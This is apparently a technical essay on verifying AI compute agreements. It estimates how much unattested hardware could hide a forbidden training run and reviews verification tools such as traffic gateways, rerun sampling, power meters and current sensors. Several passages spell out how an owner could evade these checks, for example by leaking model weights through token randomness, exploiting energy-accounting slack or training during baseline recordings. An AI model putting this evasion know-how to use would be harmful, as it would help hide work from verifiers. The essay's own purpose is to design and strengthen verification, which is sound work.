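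Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. Networks sometimes fail, so a missed deadline is ambiguous evidence. For ambiguous findings in general, they suggest first requesting clarification, then moving on to focused investigations and more intrusive checks.

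A neutral referee can make an even larger difference. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a system in which a client gives the same training job to two or more computing companies. If their results differ, the dispute goes through these steps:

1. Each company sends the referee fingerprints of the checkpoints it saved during training. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree.
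2. The companies rerun the stretch after that checkpoint and save more checkpoints, until the referee has found the first training step on which they differ.
3. They send fingerprints of every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first one with different outputs.
4. The referee carries out that one operation itself. Any company whose output doesn't match gave a false result.

The referee accepts the correct result if at least one company is honest, whether there are two companies or 100. If all of them are dishonest and give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one's false result.

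The protection requires at least twice the computation. Different chips can also round numbers differently, so Arun and colleagues had to write software that produces identical results on all of them. The software slowed training of a small language model by around 60 percent. Their method doesn't make premise 2 hold either. If a single owner ran both copies of a job, it could make them give the same false result, and the referee would never have a dispute to settle.

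### Three cases

Suppose first that one company owns all 100,000 accelerators and 90,000 of them can attest. If the theorem applied, this cluster could tolerate 44,999 hostile accelerators, but the owner controls every host. The verifier can confirm the identity and firmware of 90,000 chips, but attestation provides no evidence about the other 10,000, which are enough for a large-scale run under the lower minimum. Current attestations don't record how much work a chip has done, so the 90,000 could have done undeclared work too.

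Suppose the company had raised its coverage gradually, from 60 to 70 to 80 percent. The number of accelerators that can't attest would have fallen from 40,000 to 30,000 to 20,000. Each increase removes 10,000. The one that crosses two thirds helps the verifier no more than the other, because the verifier is concerned with how large a training run the company could hide on the remaining accelerators.

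In the second case, one company again owns the whole cluster and only half of the accelerators can attest, but the verifier monitors every cable that leaves the site. By the theorem, the attesting half does not increase the number of faults the group can survive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway for this kind of monitoring. It fingerprints all data entering or leaving the data centre and gives the verifier only the fingerprints. The verifier later picks some at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work to check that the output matches. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

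An owner could try to smuggle data out in the unused parts of a message or in the timing between messages. The gateway therefore overwrites unused header fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together, and it alters the timing. Optical splitters let the owner see everything the verifier receives. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, which partly addresses the concern behind premise 6.

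The owner could still train a secret model on the 50,000 unattested accelerators. Cankaya and colleagues say that their gateway blocks the export of results and doesn't directly prevent the computation. The gateway also depends on physical monitoring of the site, since somebody could otherwise carry the model out on a drive or lay another cable. It is still only a design, and rerunning AI workloads exactly is difficult. But if the gateway works, it will work as well with no attesting chips as with 50,000, so this cluster's owner would find it harder to get a secret model out than the owner with 90 percent coverage and no monitoring.

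In the third case, ten rival companies train one model together. Each contributes 10,000 accelerators and keeps control of them. If the nodes are the companies instead of the accelerators, the premises become much more plausible:

- The nodes have different administrators, so it is at least arguable that no more than three would conspire.
- The companies have to agree on which updates went into the model and in what order.
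- A trusted counter can stop a company from reporting different updates to different partners.
- Their contract lists the members.
- They may have no outsider they all trust, and the connections between them can be slow.

The theorem therefore applies to the companies' shared record. A group of ten companies can tolerate three dishonest members without any trusted hardware. Tolerating a fourth requires 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 companies with trusted components, so seven or eight would not help, even though both are more than two thirds of ten. Trusted components have to be counted by company because the same share of attested accelerators can produce different counts. If each company had 10,000 accelerators, and seven companies attested all of theirs while three attested none, coverage would be 70 percent, with seven trusted nodes. If each company attested 7,000, coverage would also be 70 percent, but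 all ten could have a trusted component.

The threshold doesn't settle whether the updates are good. Researchers have studied that problem, but *SENTINEL* (2026) cautions that earlier guarantees against Byzantine workers apply to training in which workers process different data and may falsify their updates to the model. Those guarantees aren't directly comparable to guarantees for training that divides the model's layers among the workers.

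### Two opposite errors

One error in applying the theorem to a single-owner cluster would be to treat 67 percent coverage as sufficient. A verifier that stopped there would leave 33,000 of the 100,000 accelerators unexamined, and an owner with something to hide would put it on those.

Trusted hardware is useful even when it covers less than two thirds of a system. In agreement protocols, a trusted leader can speed up the protocol below that threshold. In a training cluster of 100,000 accelerators, 40 percent coverage lets a verifier check the identity and firmware of 40,000 remotely and catch false declarations about either. The verifier can then concentrate its inspectors and sensors on the other 60,000, which means 7,500 servers instead of 12,500.

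The first error might lead a government to stop paying for inspections once coverage passed 67 percent. The second might lead it to postpone an agreement for years while it waited for enough new chips, even though inspections and network monitoring don't require any particular level of coverage.

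## How much unattested compute is enough to hide a training run

A verifier can calculate the coverage it needs from the number of chips, their speed, and the size and duration of the run it wants to rule out. Assume for now that the verifier knows what every attested chip did and cannot check the others. Let *N* be the number of chips, *r* the useful FLOP each performs per second, *T* the period in seconds, *C* the FLOP the forbidden run needs, and *c* the coverage.

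1. The fleet has (1 − *c*)*N* unattested chips.
2. In *T* seconds they can perform (1 − *c*)*NrT* FLOP.
3. The forbidden run doesn't fit on them if (1 − *c*)*NrT* < *C*.
4. Rearranging gives the coverage the verifier needs:

*c* > 1 − *C*/(*NrT*).

If *C* is larger than *NrT*, the whole fleet is too small for the run and the verifier needs no coverage at all.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Chips spend part of a run waiting for data and for each other, so we assume they achieve 40 percent of that, which makes *r* = 4 × 10^14. The table shows how long the unattested part of a 100,000-H100 cluster would take to complete runs of two sizes.

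| Coverage | Unattested chips | Days for 10^26 FLOP | Days for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40,000 | 72 | 7 |
| 66.7% | 33,333 | 87 | 9 |
| 70% | 30,000 | 96 | 10 |
| 80% | 20,000 | 145 | 14 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 289 | 29 |
| 95% | 5,000 | 579 | 58 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2,894 | 289 |

Halving the number of unattested chips doubles the time a hidden training run takes, whatever the starting coverage. There is therefore no threshold at two thirds, and the last few percentage points of coverage add the most time. Raising coverage from 60 to 70 percent adds 24 days to the larger run, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 290.

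The required coverage is close to two thirds in one case: the verifier of this cluster needs 68 percent to rule out a 10^26 run within 90 days. The match is a coincidence of the cluster's size, since the same rule requires 36 percent coverage for a cluster of 50,000 chips and 84 percent for one of 200,000.

The number of chips that can safely stay unattested is *C*/(*rT*), which doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. For a 10^25 FLOP run within 90 days, it is about 3,200 chips. A fleet of 5,000 chips therefore needs 36 percent coverage, a fleet of 100,000 needs 97 percent, and a fleet of a million needs 99.7 percent. An agreement that capped the number of unattested chips would work better than one that fixed a percentage, which would be too strict for small fleets or too lax for large ones.

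The cap should also account for chip speed. If the oldest chips in the three-generation cluster are H100s, and these make up the 30,000 unattested chips, a 10^26 run takes them 96 days. If the unattested chips are instead the newest, which are seven times as fast, the run takes 14 days. Coverage by chip count is 70 percent in both cases.

An owner can also train faster on the same chips by using lower precision. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov notes that 8-bit arithmetic is usually twice as fast as 16-bit on older chips, and 4.4 times as fast on NVIDIA's Rubin. If a hidden run could use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, the cap of 3,200 H100s would fall to 1,600.

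### The size of run to rule out

Existing laws offer two values for *C*. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, the AI Diffusion Framework used 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models" (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). A 2023 US executive order also tied reporting duties to training compute, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules relied on figures the developers supplied, with no independent technical way to check them.

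Lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP reduces the number of H100s that may stay unattested for 90 days from 32,000 to 3,200. For the cluster of 100,000, the share that must be attested rises from 68 to 97 percent.

Lawmakers chose these compute thresholds for a different purpose, though. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and closer evaluation, and advises regulators to update them. The filter can be crude because more careful tests follow. Nobody tests a hidden run, so *C* has to be low enough that a model trained with less compute would be tolerable even if it were never examined.

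By that standard, 10^26 now looks high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the company's Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that some of these models had advanced the frontier. A cluster could therefore meet the 68 percent requirement and still have enough unattested chips to secretly train a model comparable to many of them within 90 days.

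Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar conclusion for regulation. He said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about 100 times below the compute of leading models and would impose costs on smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028, so the lower threshold would increase coverage but also give a verifier more declared runs to check.

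Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show that anyone with 10^26 FLOP could match its best work. The disclosure covers most of the year's models, and Nesov guesses that a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.0, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. A hidden project would need equally good methods, or more compute to make up for worse ones.

### Longer runs and better algorithms

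A prover can spread a training run over more than 90 days. At 95 percent coverage, the cluster's 5,000 unattested chips can perform only 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, so the cluster passes a 90-day test for a 10^26 FLOP run. But the same chips would finish that run during the seventh 90-day period. The verifier should therefore set *T* to the duration of the longest run a prover might attempt, however often it tallies the compute.

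Progress in training methods puts a rough limit on that length. As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) cites an estimate that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the reduction at about sixfold a year.

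If a project has to keep the methods it started with, delaying the start by a day loses a day of computing but makes the remaining days more productive. When efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, the best length for a run with a fixed end date is 1/ln(*g*) years, or about 11 months for threefold growth and 7 months for sixfold growth. A project with more time than that would do better to start later. With *T* at 11 months, the cap for a 10^25 run falls from 3,200 H100s to about 870, and the cluster of 100,000 needs 99.1 percent coverage. A project that could adopt new methods partway through might run for longer.

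If the agreement is about a particular dangerous capability, better algorithms also reduce *C*. The next table starts with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and shows the coverage needed to prevent a 90-day hidden run on the same 100,000 chips from achieving it.

| Years from now | Efficiency grows threefold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| 1 | 89.3% | 94.6% |
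| 2 | 96.4% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 99.9% |

A requirement of roughly two thirds that was correct on the day of signing would be far too low a year later.

These figures may overstate how much a small hidden project gains. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. In that example, hidden runs of the size discussed here would get much of the benefit, but a project that had to shrink well below 10^25 FLOP would get less.

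Scher and Thiergart add that those with the most compute may continue to have the most capable models, since they can use the better algorithms too. If an agreement is meant only to prevent a secret project from overtaking the declared leaders, *C* can stay the same or rise. *C* has to fall if the capability would be dangerous no matter who had it.

Anthropic's disclosure led backslashN to worry about agreements that rely on monitoring compute, especially a proposal called Plan A. As backslashN describes it, Plan A would make algorithmic advances public because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If much smaller clusters can exploit them, publication also helps hidden projects. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nobody has a settled figure for that, so any value of *C* is partly a guess and needs a margin.

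### Networks and split runs

The formula assumes that all the unattested chips can work on the same run. During training, chips must keep sharing their adjustments to the model, called gradients, and chips that can't do this fast enough can't usefully pool their work.

Fixed pods with slow external links would take advantage of this. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each pod might have 128 chips, with external links that could carry text but not gradients, so the pod could still run a finished chatbot. One pod of H100s performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days and would need more than six years to reach 10^25. The verifier would then apply the formula to the largest group of unattested chips that can train together, and the total number of unattested chips would matter much less. With these limits in place, 30,000 unattested chips would be about 234 separate pods.

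The limits would hinder some permitted work, such as running models that handle images or video. They would also fail if new training methods needed less communication. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centres, and newer methods exchange gradients less often. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could split a run on 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They argue that a government determined to cheat could afford this even if it cost 30 percent more.

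If splitting a run across sites added 30 percent to its chip time, the cap on unattested chips for a 10^25 run would rise from 3,200 to about 4,200, and the required coverage of 100,000 chips would fall only from 97 to 96 percent. Splitting weakens rules that exempt small sites far more. If sites with fewer than 10,000 chips were exempt, a prover could use ten sites of 5,000 chips each and complete a 10^26 run in 75 days, including the 30 percent penalty. Coverage therefore has to be calculated over all the chips the prover owns.

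A prover can also split a run across reporting boundaries, which Ansari lists as a way around the legal thresholds. If three companies each contribute 4 × 10^24 FLOP to one model and report only their own share, none of them reaches 10^25, although the model has used 1.2 × 10^25. Counting compute by model closes this loophole only for declared work.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. A prover could do the pretraining openly, within the rules, and the reinforcement learning in secret.

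The second stage can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although o3 had the worse pretraining result. The index combines results from different test set-ups, so small gaps mean little.

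*C* should therefore be the compute the prover needs beyond what it can do openly. If a forbidden model takes 10^26 FLOP and the prover can do 90 percent of that as permitted work, only 10^25 has to stay hidden. The required coverage of the 100,000 chips then rises from 68 to 97 percent, the same change as moving from the American compute threshold to the European one.

Reinforcement learning also suits scattered chips better than pretraining does. Much of its computation is inference, in which separate copies of the model can generate attempts at tasks without exchanging gradients, so limits on the links between pods would hold it back less.

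More inference can make a finished model more capable without further training. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in *More compute, more capability* that letting AI agents spend more compute on a task changes how difficult a task they can solve. If the danger is the use of an existing model, the formula has no obvious *C*, because even a few chips can run some models. Scher and Thiergart note that a personal laptop can already run small ones. For dangerous models, they suggest keeping the weights in a few secure data centres and monitoring those closely, which doesn't depend on attesting every other chip.

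### Gaps in the accounts of attested chips

So far we have assumed that the attested chips did nothing wrong. Current attestations can't confirm this, and even good records of each chip's work may leave some of that work unexplained.

Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" to mean comparing confirmed work with the chip-hours available, to show that too few are left over for a violation. One difficulty is that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. If an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, the extra 0.5 × 10^25 could be repeated calculations or a second, secret job.

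If the verifier can't account for a share *s* of the attested chips' work, the condition becomes

[(1 − *c*) + *cs*]*NrT* < *C*.

To rule out a hidden training run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days on a 100,000-chip cluster, the unexplained share of the attested chips' work, *s*, must be below 3.2 percent, even if every chip attests. If a third of the work is unexplained, a fully attested cluster could hide as much computation as 33,000 unattested chips.

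Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all their workloads in GPU-hours, to show how much goes into making models more capable. They concede that the basic version wouldn't reliably stop companies that want to cheat, but argue that more auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. For the cluster, an error of that size would be equivalent to 6,000 chips, which could complete a 10^25 run in 48 days but would need 482 days to reach 10^26. Auditing this accurate would therefore be useful for enforcing a limit of 10^26, but inadequate for a limit of 10^25.

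Checking a sample of the attested chips can reduce *s*, but it can't reveal work on the unattested ones. Suppose a verifier examines the records of 1,000 of the 70,000 attested chips, chosen at random. If 1 percent of the 70,000 have false records, the verifier will almost certainly find at least one. But the owner knows which 30,000 chips are unattested, and those would go unchecked even if the verifier examined all 70,000 of the others.

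A test that worked on any chip would change the result. If 5,000 of the 100,000 chips were doing forbidden work, 59 random draws from the whole cluster would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

### Chips missing from the register

Inspectors still need a complete list of the cluster's chips to draw a random sample from the whole cluster. They can check that each chip sampled from a register is where it should be, but the sample can't include a chip that nobody registered.

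Let *H* be the number of chips missing from the register. These chips make true coverage lower than the verifier's figure, as in the example of the hidden site, and the verifier can't calculate the difference without knowing *H*.

Small errors in the chip register matter when the cap on unattested chips is low. Suppose 97,000 of 100,000 registered H100s attest. The other 3,000 are just under the cap of about 3,215 for a 10^25 run within 90 days, so 215 unregistered chips are enough to reach it. True coverage would then be 96.8 percent instead of 97. If every registered chip attested, 3,215 unregistered ones would be enough. In a country with a million chips, a register that missed one in 300 would miss enough chips for the run.

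A verifier can allow for this by subtracting its highest plausible estimate of *H* from the cap. If a state might have 2,000 hidden chips, only about 1,200 of its registered ones can stay unattested. If it might have 4,000, even attesting every registered chip would not rule out the run.

Scher and Thiergart wrote that millions of AI chips already existed and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tracked them centrally. Registering only the best-known companies wouldn't be enough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

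New chips are easier to count, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, then use cameras and exit checks to confirm that it stays there. Scher and Thiergart think this is technically possible now, though politically difficult. Alternatively, servers around the world could check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing its reply, which limits how far the chip can be from each server. This would take at least two years to develop, and somebody who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be elsewhere.

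They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could complete a 10^25 run in 58 days. Around 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centre power doesn't go to AI. Searching might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but one such site could hold more than 15 times the cap.

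A register also needs a definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart use the criteria in American export controls, which leave out most GPUs not meant for data centres. If owners found a way to train a large model on pooled gaming GPUs, even a complete register of AI chips would not include those GPUs. Scher and Thiergart expect that whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting enough of them for a large run.

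## Checking the accelerators that cannot attest

The coverage formula assumes that the verifier knows nothing about an unattested chip, so all of its capacity could go into hidden training. Other evidence can reduce that allowance. Let *w* be the share of the unattested chips' capacity that could still be hidden work once the verifier has taken this evidence into account. A run doesn't fit if

(1 − *c*)*wNrT* < *C*,

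so the number of chips that can stay unattested rises from *C*/(*rT*) to *C*/(*wrT*). For a 10^25 FLOP run within 90 days, the cap is about 3,200 H100s when *w* is 1 and 32,000 when *w* is 0.1. The cluster of 100,000 then needs 68 percent coverage instead of 97. The closeness to two thirds is again a coincidence, since the requirement would be 36 percent if *w* were 0.05.

Some evidence leaves *w* unchanged but still helps, because it makes the results of hidden work hard to move out of the building or stops the hidden chips from working together.

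### Records of what leaves the building

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose lets a verifier challenge random records of a data centre's traffic, whether or not the chips behind it can attest. Suppose a share *p* of the records are false. One random record is genuine with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* random records are all genuine with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

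1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With *p* = 0.001 and *k* = 3,200, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999^3200, or about 4 percent, so the chance of detection is the 96 percent that Cankaya and colleagues quote. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 3/*p* challenges.

Cheating may be hard to catch because the owner may need very few false records. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs serving a chatbot sends out at most 40 gigabytes per second, or about 311 million gigabytes in 90 days. A secret model of 1,000 gigabytes would be roughly three millionths of that. If records are all the same size, 3,200 challenges give only a 1 percent chance of checking part of the model, and a 95 percent chance takes more than 900,000. The traffic estimate is deliberately high, and if the real figure were a twentieth of it, about 47,000 challenges would give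 a 95 percent chance.

The owner has to keep the original data to answer challenges. At the high estimate, storing a year of data would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. Nobody has built the gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at that higher speed.

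The largest remaining leak is through the chatbot's own answers. A language model produces text as tokens (words or parts of words), usually choosing each one partly at random. Even if the verifier knows the random numbers, rerunning the model on other hardware doesn't always give the same token, so the verifier has to tolerate some mismatches. An owner can use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the owner could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the 1,000-gigabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the cluster is fully busy and the owner controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

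Some hidden work would need to send very little data out of the data centre. A secret model, for example, could stay inside and send out only short answers. Cankaya and colleagues concede that no gateway can stop every bit.

### Why honest computers disagree

The mismatches come from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each step, so the order of a sum can change its result. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in a common 16-bit format, in which the largest number is 65,504:

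- (65,504 − 65,504) + 1 = 1.
- 65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 0, because the format has no way to store −65,503 and rounds it back to −65,504.

A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel units, and different types of GPU combine the parts differently. Badash and colleagues found a four-term calculation that gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S GPU and 0.0020 on its A100. Over a training run such differences add up, so two honest computers end up with different models. A verifier who reruns a job and gets a different result can't immediately tell whether the owner cheated.

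One solution is to make every machine round in the same way. The software that Arun and colleagues wrote for this worked only when each copy of a job ran on a single GPU. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, extended it to a cluster and used it to pretrain a 1.6-billion-parameter model from start to finish. They fixed the order in which machines combine their gradients, and they arranged the training data in a single sequence that doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. Anyone can replay one step of the run on an ordinary computer and get the same bits.

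Replaying the entire run on one machine would take too long, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They published the training data, the code and a copy of the model from every hundredth step. A government hiding its methods from a rival would be unlikely to publish these, but inspectors could replay steps inside a secure facility. The largest models are also far bigger than the one they published.

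Reproducible software slows down the owner's training. Badash and colleagues instead imitate the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, which leaves the owner's software unchanged. In tests on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, their imitation matched every result, including multiplications of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. It covers only matrix multiplication, though that is most of the work in training. The verifier also has to know which GPU the owner used. An attesting chip can prove its GPU model remotely, but an inspector would have to identify the chips that cannot attest.

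A verifier can also accept small differences. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each type of operation, so the owner can use normal software at full speed. *DiFR* (2025) predicts that statistical checks will remain necessary for inference wherever providers use a mixture of GPUs and software. However, a cheater can exploit any difference the verifier accepts.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

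A small amount of trusted hardware can check a much larger amount of untrusted hardware by rerunning only a sample of its work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. In the paper's setting, a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model whose weights the company keeps secret. The GPUs that do the fine-tuning don't have to attest.

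1. The company divides the training into blocks. Each block covers a few of the model's layers for a few training steps.
2. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends the customer their fingerprints.
3. The customer then picks some blocks at random.
4. A TEE on an ordinary processor reruns those blocks from the saved numbers and checks that the results agree.

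The customer has to wait for the fingerprints before choosing which blocks to check, because a company that knew the choice in advance could limit its cheating to the other blocks.

AFTUNE slowed the fine-tuning of two language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, by 11 to 36 percent, depending on block size. In one test, the GPUs needed 76 seconds to fine-tune the smaller model on 2,048 examples, while the TEE needed 48 seconds to rerun a single block of four layers and eight steps. Checking every block would take far longer than the training, although several TEEs can check different blocks at once.

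If *j* blocks contain tampering and the customer checks a share *q* of all blocks, the chance of catching it is approximately 1 − (1 − *q*)^*j*. A company that skips half of the training steps affects so many blocks that checking 5 percent of all blocks catches it 99.3 percent of the time. If the company instead alters a fifth of the model's parameters at a single step, it affects so few that checking 30 percent of all blocks catches it only about half the time.

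AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences between the GPU and the TEE. For training, Jin and colleagues found that attacks on the parameters succeeded only with changes far larger than these differences. For inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, some changes that altered a model's answers were no larger than the rounding errors. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking inference.

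AFTUNE requires trust in the TEE and its maker. Arun and colleagues' refereed method requires only that at least one of the companies running the same job is honest. If the companies save 20 checkpoints at each stage of the search, they have to repeat less than 6 percent of the training to find the single operation that the referee recomputes.

The owner of a single cluster has no independent partner to run the second copy, so the verifier would have to run it. To rerun 1 percent of the work of 30,000 unattested accelerators, the verifier would need about 300 equally fast accelerators of its own. The owner might not trust the verifier's copy either, but the referee's part is small enough for a modest neutral computer to do.

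Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both kinds of trust. They prove mathematically that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else about it. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a 90-day training run would take almost 250 years to prove on the same hardware.

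All these methods check only work that the owner has declared. An accelerator that trains a secret model produces no fingerprints for AFTUNE and no disagreement for a referee. Reruns can still limit hidden work indirectly, because a chip busy with confirmed work has less time for anything else. If the confirmed jobs use 90 percent of the unattested chips' capacity, *w* is at most 0.1, and the cluster needs 68 percent coverage.

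That figure depends on how much capacity the confirmed jobs actually used. An owner could declare that a job took 1,000 chip-hours, finish it in 800 with better software, and use the other 200 for a secret run. The verifier would rerun the job, get the right answer, and miss the deception unless it also knew how fast the job could run.

### What electricity reveals

An electricity meter could help detect that kind of deception, since every operation uses energy and the verifier can install the meter outside the chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a meter would miss if the owner was trying to evade it.

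The answer depends on how much the energy used per operation can vary. In tests on an A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference comes from the number format. If the verifier knows that the declared work used a 16-bit format, the range narrows to between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and the remaining variation depends mainly on the data. Multiplying by zero, for example, uses less energy than multiplying by other numbers.

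An owner can exploit this range by running the declared work on data that takes little energy to process. The verifier has to allow for 2.19 picojoules per operation, so if the declared work uses only 1.10, the other 1.09 are available for hidden work. A hidden 8-bit operation can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation leaves enough energy for about two hidden ones. The verifier also can't be sure how much power the chip draws apart from its calculations, which gives the owner another 41 watts.

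The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the declared work uses 42 percent of the chip's capacity, which leaves 58 percent. Because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, the hidden work can then reach 1.16 times the most the chip could do in the declared 16-bit format over the whole period.

This is an upper limit, and no real program may be able to reach it. Kimpson and colleagues also ran pairs of honest and dishonest jobs that used the same total energy, and hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The coverage calculations assume that a training run achieves 40 percent of a chip's peak speed, so a meter could miss as many operations as an entire chip contributes to a training run. However, the operations that used the least energy in their tests only multiplied zeros and would not train anything.

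The limit falls if the verifier has more information. Each row of the table adds to the information in the rows above it. The last two columns apply the results to a 10^25 FLOP run within 90 days on the cluster of 100,000 H100s, assuming that H100s behave like the A100s that Kimpson and colleagues measured.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | H100s that can stay unattested | Coverage needed |
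|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 3,200 | 97% |
| Energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 3,800 | 96% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic examples | 0.071 | 18,100 | 82% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its other power use was never at the lowest level | 0.059 | 21,800 | 78% |

The second row requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, because speed and voltage change together and voltage affects energy use. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and that without one the limit stays at about 1. The third row relies on an assumption about what the owner wants to hide. Kimpson and colleagues also took their measurements from a counter inside the chip instead of an external meter, and they have no limit for a building where many chips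 share a power supply. The 78 percent is therefore the best result that could be achieved with this evidence under favourable assumptions.

A chip's electric current may be more useful for finding out what kind of work it is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of an H200, a newer NVIDIA GPU, and recorded the current about 200,000 times per second. A program learned the patterns of three permitted activities: reading prompts, generating text and idling. It then flagged anything that looked different, without having seen any examples of AI training.

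The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways, such as by running it alongside permitted inference on the same GPU. In a continuous test, the program caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds. Kimpson notes that earlier programs, which learned from examples of training, sometimes did much worse on disguises they hadn't seen, with detection falling to 43 percent in one study.

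The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one GPU. At that rate, 30,000 GPUs would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. A verifier might respond only when thousands of GPUs raised alarms together, as they should in a large hidden run. Kimpson tested only one GPU, with a small model and disguises that were not designed to defeat this program.

The owner controls the chip while the verifier records the permitted patterns, so the owner could secretly run training during the recording. In one test, Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level. The program then missed one type of disguised training completely, and nothing appeared wrong because it raised fewer false alarms than before. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and later test the program with training they ran themselves.

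The method also works best on chips that aren't supposed to train anything. If the owner declares a training run, the permitted patterns include training, so a secret run may look much the same as the declared one. When ordinary fine-tuning made up 7 percent of the program's own training data, the program failed to flag another fine-tuning run at all.

### Recorders at the points that gradients must cross

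The two-thirds theorem sets a threshold for the number of trusted nodes, regardless of where they are in the network, because it assumes that every node can send messages directly to every other. In many networks, messages have to pass through other nodes, so a few trusted nodes in the right places can make a large difference.

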